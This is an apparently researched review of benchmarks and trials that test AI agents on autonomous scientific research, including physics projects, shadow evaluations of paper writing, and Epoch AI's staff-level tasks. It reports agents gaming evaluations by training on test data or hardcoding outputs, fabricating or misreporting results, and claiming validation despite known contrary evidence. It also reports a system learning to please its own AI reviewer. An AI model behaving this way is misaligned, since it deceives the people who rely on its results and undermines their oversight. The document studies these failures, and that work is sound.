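You et al. asked the contributors to explain why GPT-6 Astra had failed their tasks, and a core team of physicists checked the explanations against the records. They analysed 143 failed rollouts, in which the model ran at a slightly lower reasoning setting than for the results in the table. A rollout could have several faults. Weak rigour appeared in 48% of the rollouts, missing expert intuition in 34%, poor use of the literature in 27%, and missed or misunderstood instructions in 26%. Coding errors and gaps in the model's knowledge of physics were less common.

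Weak rigour often took the form of a circular check. In one task, the agent had to simulate many designs and learn which ones give a high yield. In one attempt, it simulated many designs differently from the reference, then checked its results with the same model that had produced them. A mistake in that model would affect both the results and the check, so the check would not reveal it.

The agent also overlooked unusual cases. For a task on dark energy, it wrote a program to measure a characteristic distance in how galaxies are spread through space. The program returned a precise value even when the data contained no such distance. The later steps were correct, so a reader of the paper could easily have trusted the whole analysis.

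The agent made a more worrying error in a task on how polymers scatter radiation. It kept an incorrect sign in one of its rules and tuned other parameters to try to make the results fit. It then claimed in the paper to have validated the model, although it had described the unresolved problem in an appendix. Like the multi-agent systems whose failed runs Claude annotated, it had evidence against its result and failed to act on it. Sous (2026), a physicist who took part in the Yale audit, gives a similar account from experience in *Is Physics Dead?*, finding that models drift during a research project, forget what they have already established and often struggle to identify the next meaningful step.

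A lack of intuition is harder to judge. One clear case was a task about finding good settings for soldering electronic components. The agent's estimates of the risk of defects barely changed under conditions that an engineer would recognise as dangerous, such as too much solder, which can cause short circuits. In other cases, the contributor knew from months of work which effect mattered, and another physicist might have missed it too. On a graphene task, for example, the reviewers thought an inexperienced human might have made the same omission as the agent.

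Fabrication was rare. The reviewers found it in two of the 168 rollouts.

### How far to trust the grading

The review also found nine rollouts that should have passed. Eight had failed because of faults in the tasks and one because the AI reviewer made a mistake. In one case the agent's numbers were correct, but the task required a grid so large that the program hit an error. Counting all nine as passes raises GPT-6 Astra's pass rate at this setting from 14.9% to 20.2%. You et al. then repaired the tasks and reran or regraded the affected rollouts, which gave 19.6%, so the published rates already include most of the correction. They compare these faults to the ones Ansari et al. found in closed-question benchmarks, but correcting those added 26 to 55 points on the specialist sets.

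The rubric may also sometimes be too lenient. In a simulation of a magnetic system, GPT-6 Astra passed all three times, although it found several candidate solutions and could not tell which were physically relevant.

The choice of AI reviewer makes some difference. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the official results. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade rollouts from the first round, passes rose from 25 to 26 for GPT-6 Astra and from 37 to 44 for Claude Opus 5.5 itself. Either Claude graded its own work too leniently or GPT-5.6 Sol graded it too strictly, but even 44 passes is only 27% of Claude's regraded rollouts.

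### Taking the guidance away

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a person's guidance helps agents by giving them the same project with different amounts of instruction. FrontierPhysics can't show this because it always leaves the method to the agent. The 60 tasks in *ASI-Bench* come from 11 fields, including biology, materials science and robotics. Only the prompt changes between versions of a task, while the goal, data, required outputs and scoring stay fixed.

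In one task, the agent receives measurements of a pattern that evolves over a two-dimensional surface and must predict how it will look later. At the first level, the prompt gives the equation that governs the pattern, the numerical method for solving it and the formulas for each time step, so the agent mainly has to write the program. At the second level, the prompt describes the kind of equation and suggests suitable families of methods. At the third, the agent gets only the goal and the data. The fourth level adds distractions, including irrelevant news and misleading notes from an imaginary colleague who suspects a different kind of equation.

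Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Configuration | Full guidance | Method only | Goal and data only | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lower setting | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
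| GPT-5.5 | 57.6 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered scores by 21.8 points on average, and removing the method as well lowered them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure rather than choosing the method. Distractions made practically no difference. Agents used the most tokens when they knew only the method, 59% more than when they had the full procedure.

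That interpretation is plausible, but the first step removes more than instructions. In the pattern task, it also removes the equation and the meaning of its parameters, so the agent has to infer these facts about the system from data. A full procedure also settles choices on which experts might differ. Without it, an agent may lose points for a defensible choice because its result doesn't match the reference. Human researchers would also do worse without the equation, but nobody has measured how much worse.

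ASI-Bench is still the most direct test of the autonomy claim among these benchmarks, because it isolates one of the five research decisions, how to design the work. People choose the problem, and a program scores the result. The stronger model depends less on guidance when designing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting kept 72% of its score when it had only the goal and data, while the average configuration kept 52%. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol at the same reasoning setting, the score rose by about 5 points with full guidance and by nearly 12 without any. Only the gain without guidance is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

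The scaffold also affected scores. Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 over the four levels in its developer's own scaffold and 27.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Zhou and colleagues published the ASI-Bench results in August 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were released. Those models pass about three times as many FrontierPhysics rollouts as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ASI-Bench scores are probably out of date.

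### Rediscovering published results

A cheaper way to build a project benchmark is to take a published paper, hide it from agents and ask them to reach its findings. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does this with 40 papers from ten fields. The agent receives the research question, related literature and the raw data. An AI judge compares its report with the hidden paper, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5.

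Most agents scored above 70 for the professionalism of their reports, but this score had little to do with how much of the original paper's science they recovered. In a task on testing a quantum computer, the best agent correctly found that accuracy falls as the circuit gets deeper, but it scored only 27 because it left out the paper's model explaining the errors and most of its cross-checks.

*ResearchClawBench* attributes most failures to experimental designs or evidence that don't match the published paper's, or to the absence of that paper's central finding. Two competent teams can analyse the same data differently, so a different design is not always a mistake. The judge can award more than 50 to a study that is better than the published one, but its criteria come from the published one, so an agent that used an unexpected approach could score badly for good work. *ResearchClawBench*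 acknowledges that judging truly new conclusions would need a different method.

*PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) resembles a long examination. It turns 100 recent theoretical and computational papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into multi-part tasks. Models could run code, but web search was disabled so that they could not look up the papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.4.

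The sample task, on a theory of interacting fields on a grid, specifies the size of the grid, the strength of the interaction and the quantities to compute. One reference answer has ten decimal places. The parts are also fairly independent, so an early mistake does not ruin the rest, as it might in a real project. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks give more background than a researcher would have and omit the work of ruling out wrong hypotheses.

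About half of the errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on PRL-Bench involved the wrong concept or formula, whereas GPT-6 Astra's failures on FrontierPhysics mostly did not. This difference may reflect the models as well as the tasks. GPT-6 Astra has since correctly answered 98% of the 50 unpublished research-level problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026), so current models would probably score much higher on PRL-Bench too. Raju's problems also have definite answers, so this result reflects competence more than autonomy.

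Agents from early 2026 struggled to reproduce published research even when given the paper. *PRBench* tests whether agents can reproduce a physics paper's results from scratch. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%, and no agent reproduced any paper from end to end. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that runs the AstaBench science tests, likewise reported in the spring that models able to solve individual subtasks could not necessarily carry out a full workflow.

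Rediscovery is a useful test because the question was worth asking, the data were good enough to answer it, and the agent's work can be compared with a finished study. These same features make research look more orderly than it is. Journals seldom publish projects that led nowhere, so the agent never has to recognise that the data cannot answer the question or that the idea isn't worth pursuing.

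### Projects with a number to improve

Agents do much better when the whole project has one measurable goal. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 published benchmarks for machine learning models trained for scientific purposes, such as forecasting carbon in forests or designing RNA. Each agent had 12 hours and eight powerful processors to try to improve on the best published model. On every benchmark, at least one agent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4%, without any human help during the runs.

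Most of the gains came from standard engineering, such as tuning the learning rate or enlarging the model, and methods specific to the scientific problem were rare. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the program for detecting volcanic cones in pictures of Mars with another well-known one, and the accuracy score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The published models may also have been easy to beat, since a team that introduces a benchmark has little reason to spend long improving its own model.

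Agents asked to improve a score can cheat to raise it. In a pilot study with the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data during training or writing the final outputs directly into the program. Zhong and colleagues then hid the test data and had separate agents run the evaluation and look for misconduct. They found none in the main experiment.

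The researchers also tried adding general instructions on how to develop research ideas, manage experiments and stop at intervals to go through a checklist. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and the agents tried more varied methods that suited the scientific problem. The model was evidently capable of better research than it did by default, but people had to notice that the agents settled too early on small adjustments and write the instructions that corrected this.

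## Open-ended research judged by experts

In an important part of research, nobody yet knows what a good result would look like. Tests with a hidden reference result or a score to improve leave this part out, so an expert has to read and judge the work. In the most careful trial of this kind, agents did all the engineering for two machine learning projects but wrote papers that specialists firmly rejected. Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, and in one developer's own trial human reviewers rated them as highly as accepted papers, but these successes are weaker evidence of autonomous research than they seem.

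### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One, from a group including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data from a set of worked examples. TabPFN's accuracy can drop without warning when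 new data differ from the examples. The task was to design an alarm that detects such a drop without access to the correct answers, ignores harmless changes in the data, and exploits something specific to this type of model.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, a separate allowance for computing experiments, its own virtual machine and full web access. Each could also get AI reviews of its drafts from three outside tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The papers' authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. People intervened to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final version.

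The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

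They nevertheless rejected both papers. David Africa gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject"), and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject"). The TabPFN agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen agreed from his own work that those signals fail, but he called the agent's reasoning "proof by example", since the failure of several signals does not show that all of them would fail.

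The agent then recommended an alarm based only on the model's outputs, which Nguyen thought was either an existing method or a fraction of one. The alarm's chance of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one was 0.76 for artificial changes to the data but 0.60 for real ones, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Five failures in the agents' logs

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five recurring failures. The most basic was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, such as cheerfulness and formality, and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list. But it had trained the models on text typical of those traits, so a model could score well just by learning the vocabulary. Africa called the measure potentially circular.

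The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The AI reviews raised many of the points that the experts later made, including that the traits were hand-picked. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

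The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left. A human researcher might have started again, but the agent never returned to the search and instead wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their instructions may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to report failure.

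Both agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished the project with almost two thirds of its model credits unspent, and the TabPFN agent had 59% left. One of the agents declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of instructions. Each could get one paid review from refine.ink, the strongest of the reviewing tools, but only one did. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

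Automated checks and better instructions might repair some of these faults. A program can count pages, and general research instructions helped Claude Opus 4.6 on projects with a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues had already tried to fix one fault, committing too early. After seeing it in pilot agents, they barred agents from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still settled too soon. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it repeated one of the habits it was supposed to correct by making sweeping changes based on a single example.

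However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more attractive. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

### The repeat and the limits of two cases

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers reran the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen method at scale or writing the paper. It found a real dataset with a natural shift in its data, but again reported a negative result without a new contribution. Since one model spent too little and the other too much, a larger budget alone would probably not have made either project succeed.

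Two papers are a very small sample, and both concern machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to the question, and had coauthored the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases may have lowered the scores, but probably not by enough to change the verdict. The agents' own AI reviewers had no stake in the outcome and mostly returned "weak reject", only a step or two above the experts' ratings.

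The evaluation also lacks a human control. Nobody has asked a capable newcomer to answer either question in six days, and such a person might well have failed too. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. But the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time might not have fixed.

Newer models may do better, as GPT-6 Astra did on FrontierPhysics. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They left Fable 5 out of the main experiment because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

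### What an accepted paper is worth

A more common test is to submit AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 for double-blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language technology accepted a paper by its system Zochi that year, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

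Blind review removes the bias of graders who know the author is a machine, but it is a noisy measure. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Reviewers may also be judging work outside their speciality, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every detail.

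Because of that noise, readers need to know how many papers a developer submitted to interpret the number accepted. Suppose one developer submits twenty AI-written papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance, and another, with a better system, submits four that each have a 50% chance. Each can expect two acceptances, and if they announce only those, the two systems look equally good. The weaker system has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can easily make twenty attempts.

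AI Scientist-v2's record is more informative than most because the number of submissions is known, but one acceptance in three submissions is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The count also omits any drafts that people discarded before submission, and choosing the best draft takes research judgement. Closer reading can reveal faults that a review misses. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Beel and colleagues found that Sakana's AI Scientist labelled established techniques as new and produced papers with unfinished sections and missing figures.

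### Four attempts, three failures

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts, including those that failed, to take a machine learning idea to a finished paper with simple scaffolding. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and planned the research, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. The agents produced ideas by combining pairs of published papers. People chose the final four after asking the researchers who wrote those papers about the ideas' quality and feasibility.

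Three projects failed during the experiments or their evaluation. One of them was supposed to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated environment. When training ran into computing limits after 1% of its steps, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one, which it described as in line with cutting-edge research. The code could now run, but it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra repeatedly saw agents drift from the plan in this way, and also saw them fall back on what was common in their training data. For example, an agent told to search for the latest version of a software library skipped the search and installed the version familiar from its training data.

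The agents also forgot earlier decisions, declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, lacked specialist knowledge and designed weak experiments. These failures overlap with those in the shadow evaluations.

The fourth project tested whether jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, can be detected by how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it gets the same prompt several times. The paper reported that the method fails and explained why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the paper along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept, and the human reviewer pointed out that it compared the method mostly with simple alternatives. A third AI reviewer gave it the top mark and found no significant weaknesses.

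On the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra rated the writing as at least 95% AI work, but they also describe two rounds of editing by people working with Claude Code, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. People had picked the idea, and they usually decided when to abandon a failing experiment. So of the five research decisions, the system made most of those about designing and running the test, while people did much of the judging. The models date from 2025, so the success rate of one in four is weak evidence about current systems, and the record of where people had to step in is more useful.

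### ScientistTwo and its AI reviewers

The strongest claim for autonomous research papers comes from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system problems from 107 papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences. For each problem, the system looked for weaknesses in the published method, proposed improvements, tested them on a small part of the data and then on all of it, and removed components that did not help. It then wrote a paper and revised it in response to an AI reviewer, running any extra experiments the reviewer requested.

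ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The median gain was 7.7%, but a few very large gains pulled the average up to 25.2%. One of its inventions corrects forecasts using similar stretches of past data. It reduced the average squared error from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%, an improvement similar in size to those reported in many human papers.

Two AI reviewers assessed the papers. ScholarPeer, which the system also used to revise its drafts, accepted 91.9% of them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in development, accepted 72.1%, or 62 papers. This is 58% of the 107 problems, including failures. The table gives the results for problems from ICML 2026 spotlight papers.

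| Papers on the ICML problems | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 79.7% | 96.9% |
| ScientistTwo, before revision | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| ScientistTwo, after one round | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 93.9% | 69.4% |

Both reviewers rated the papers higher after the first round of revision, so the extra experiments probably improved them. After the second round, only ScholarPeer, whose comments the system was answering, rated them higher still. By then ScholarPeer preferred the AI papers to the human ones, while the Stanford reviewer clearly preferred the human ones. The system seems to have learned partly to satisfy its own reviewer.

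Even the independent reviewer's verdicts need caution. The agents in the shadow evaluations also used the Stanford tool. It was the most lenient reviewer they had, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. AI reviewers also have known biases. Ding and colleagues report that they overrate papers written by language models, mark down statements that disclose risks and reward overconfident claims. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* adds that rewording a paper without changing its content can alter its score. On the other hand, the two reviewers in Google's test accepted none of the five papers they assessed from AI Scientist-v2 and Zochi, although human reviewers had approved work from both systems.

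Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced researchers compare 33 of the papers with accepted papers written by humans. On a scale where 3 means parity, the AI papers averaged 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of comparisons and datasets, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. These ratings are better evidence than the AI reviews, though they come from the system's developers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no public release of ScientistTwo that would let outsiders check the results.

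ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed in the shadow evaluations, for its coding, along with Gemini 3.6 Flash. It spent a similar amount, about $3,800 per problem, and took less time. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from the task, the scaffold or the grading. ScientistTwo's scaffold forced it to try many ideas and compare them on real datasets, which the shadow agents failed to do. But each of its problems also came with a published method to beat, working code and a way to measure success, while the shadow agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Running ScientistTwo on a shadow evaluation would help separate these explanations.

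Nam and colleagues say that the system does not yet consistently reach spotlight quality, and that future work should move beyond local refinements of existing methods. Their checks also found that, before a final repair step, the method described in 11 of 49 papers did not match the code that had produced the results. A reader of the papers alone would miss this mismatch.

### Discovering invented laws

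Expert graders can disagree about the quality of a paper. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, avoided this problem by testing AI on invented laws of nature. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so remembered facts were of little use. ARIA's own system, Albert, had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. Separate agents within Albert proposed hypotheses, chose which to test and ran the experiments.

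Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship, while GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen steeply in the preceding six months.

Albert therefore learned some unfamiliar rules from its own experiments, which counts against the view that language models can only rearrange what they have read. But the scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world, which raises scores just as pass@3 does. It also did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent that reported three true rules and two false ones scored the same as one that reported only the three true ones, even though the false rules would mislead a scientist who relied on them. ARIA had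 no human scientists explore the worlds for comparison.

In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. Rowstron and Chadha regard this as sensible, since old logs are useful evidence, and see the flaw as the test's poor isolation. They blocked access to the logs.

A separate task asked Albert to find a good alloy by mixing 40 ingredients. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the fifteenth lowered the score. ARIA ran each model 50 times in each of several set-ups. Letting the agents write their own programs, or pass general advice from one run to the next, helped surprisingly little. With programming allowed, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini models often wrote search programs so large that they hit the time limit. In one GPT-5.4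 run, the agent cut an oversized program down to test just two candidates and finished after 21 experiments. As in the shadow evaluations, the agents often knew a suitable technique but misjudged how much of it they could use with the resources they had.

### Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

Most research work consists of smaller jobs than writing a whole paper. Epoch AI tested models on such jobs from its own work in a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff set the rubric at the level they expect of a colleague, so a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

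*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

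In one failure especially relevant to autonomous research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Instead of raising the limit and starting again, it presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, and repeating the experiment with the same settings would probably have given a similar result. Only someone who asked why so many answers were missing would have found the mistake. Most researchers make such mistakes in a first pilot, but a competent one would look at the empty answers before interpreting them.

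In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

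An AI system can average 82% without finishing a single task because, as in a long project, missing one requirement means failing the whole task. Work at that level may still save an employee many hours if checking and fixing it takes less time than doing the task from scratch.

The tasks also change as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, a result of zero will mean only that models fail the remaining tasks.

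## Whether higher-scoring models do better research

The evidence that test scores can predict which models do better research is much stronger than the evidence that a model's score shows roughly what research it can do. In physics, a broad index of benchmark results ranks models in almost the same order as their pass rates on whole research projects. But models that answer nearly all closed questions correctly still fail most of those projects.

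### One model on two physics benchmarks

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 87.5% on the corrected version of CritPt but passes only 7.1% of its rollouts on FrontierPhysics. Part of the gap arises because FrontierPhysics requires an acceptable paper as well as correct numbers. You and colleagues found that the model passed 33 of 168 rollouts (19.6%) on the numerical tests alone. Ignoring the paper would close about 12 of the 80 percentage points, although the criteria for the paper eliminated 21 of the 33 rollouts with correct numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the reviewer, so a rival model's bias cannot explain those rejections.

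The other 68 points come mainly from the task, and much of that could simply be errors accumulating. If a project has 12 parts and a model gets each one right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole project right 20% of the time. Nobody has counted the parts of a FrontierPhysics task, but 12 is a modest number for research that originally took weeks. A low pass rate therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a special talent for research.

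Accumulation is probably not the whole explanation, though. When GPT-6 Astra failed, it often checked a result with the same faulty model that had produced it, and closed questions give little opportunity for that mistake. Experts had also repaired the CritPt questions, whereas an agent on a project has to notice missing assumptions itself.

A similar gap appeared earlier with much easier science. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) reports that in 2022, models that earned an A on a multiple-choice school science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation covering the same material. An agent there might have to measure the boiling point of an unknown substance with a thermometer and a stove, rather than pick the boiling point of water from a list. The exam grade was a poor guide to practical skill in 2022, but by early 2025 the leading models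 scored in the low 80s on ScienceWorld. On DiscoveryWorld, a harder simulation in which agents plan their own investigations, some of the best systems completed about 20% of the more difficult tasks, compared with about 70% for scientists with advanced degrees.

### An index of benchmarks against whole projects

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score, and it estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The index is broader than an examination score because it covers software engineering as well as mathematics and science.

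Nine of the models on FrontierPhysics also have an index value. The values for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Lee, and the other seven come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. Neither source includes Claude Opus 5.5, which scores highest on FrontierPhysics.

| Model | Capabilities index | Passed numerical tests | Passed whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
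| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 20.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.86 | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.21 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.24 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The two orders are nearly identical. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.96 between the index and the overall pass rate, and 0.98 between the index and the numerical pass rate, where 1 means identical orders and unrelated orders average 0. The index values are estimates that Epoch AI refits as new results arrive, and Lee's later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 162. The 90% intervals for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost completely, but swapping the two models lowers the correlation with the overall pass rate only to 0.94. Epoch AI also lists an August version of DeepSeek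 V4 Pro at 155.18, which would still rank last.

With nine models, a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a true value from about 0.8 to 0.99. Even that range assumes that the models are independent, which they aren't, since four of the nine come from OpenAI. The bottom five models passed between one and six rollouts each, so a little luck could change their order. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so index values and research results would rise together even if the skills behind them had little to do with each other.

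OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models on the same day, so release date cannot explain the differences between them. Sol scores highest on the index, followed by Terra and then Luna, and they passed 19.6%, 16.1% and 12.5% of the numerical tests, respectively. The order was the same at a lower reasoning setting (15.5%, 9.5% and 8.9%), though three models are a very small sample.

The index may even predict how well a model will do on a benchmark once other models have results on it. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 average 157.1 on the index and pass 3.0% of rollouts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol average 161.3 and pass 8.3%. If the pass rate grows by a constant factor per index point, it doubles about every 2.8 points. Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 two points above GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra four points above it, which gives predicted pass rates of 13% and 21%. The actual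 rates were 11.3% and 23.2%.

This is an after-the-fact calculation from a few dozen successful rollouts, and the doubling has to slow down well before the pass rate reaches 100%. But it suggests that small differences on the index can mean large differences in research. Epoch AI similarly estimates that, when it launched the index, five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. Neither relationship could have been worked out from the index alone, because a score of 161 doesn't indicate that a model will pass 7% or 9% of physics projects rather than 60%.

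### Cases where scores mislead

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which also combines many tests, would have given a worse prediction. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on that index. On FrontierPhysics, however, Astra passed more than three times as many rollouts as Sol, one of the largest improvements in agents' research.

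Even a test in the same subject can rank models in the wrong order. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 trailed both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra on CritPt. On FrontierPhysics, however, it passed 16 rollouts, compared with 12 for Sol and 6 for Terra. The difference from Sol could be chance, but the difference from Terra is less likely to be. The order may have changed because the published CritPt scores were unreliable, as the Yale audit found, and unreliable marking can affect models' order as well as their scores. It may also have changed because a broad index reflects programming and other skills that a project needs but a physics question does not.

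How the projects are marked affects how the models rank on them. Gemini 4 Argon passed the numerical tests almost as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol passed the whole task more than twice as often.

The most recent models provide the clearest counterexample. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the Epoch Capabilities Index with nearly equal scores, but Hong found Claude Fable 5.2 17 points ahead on Epoch AI's own work. Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Among the previous versions, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software, and Epoch AI's daily work involves a lot of programming and data analysis but very little mathematical proof.

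But Claude Fable 5.2 isn't better at every kind of real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including biology, materials science and hardware design, though they consider the model bad at software engineering. When two models' index scores are this close, the type of work probably matters more than the difference in score.

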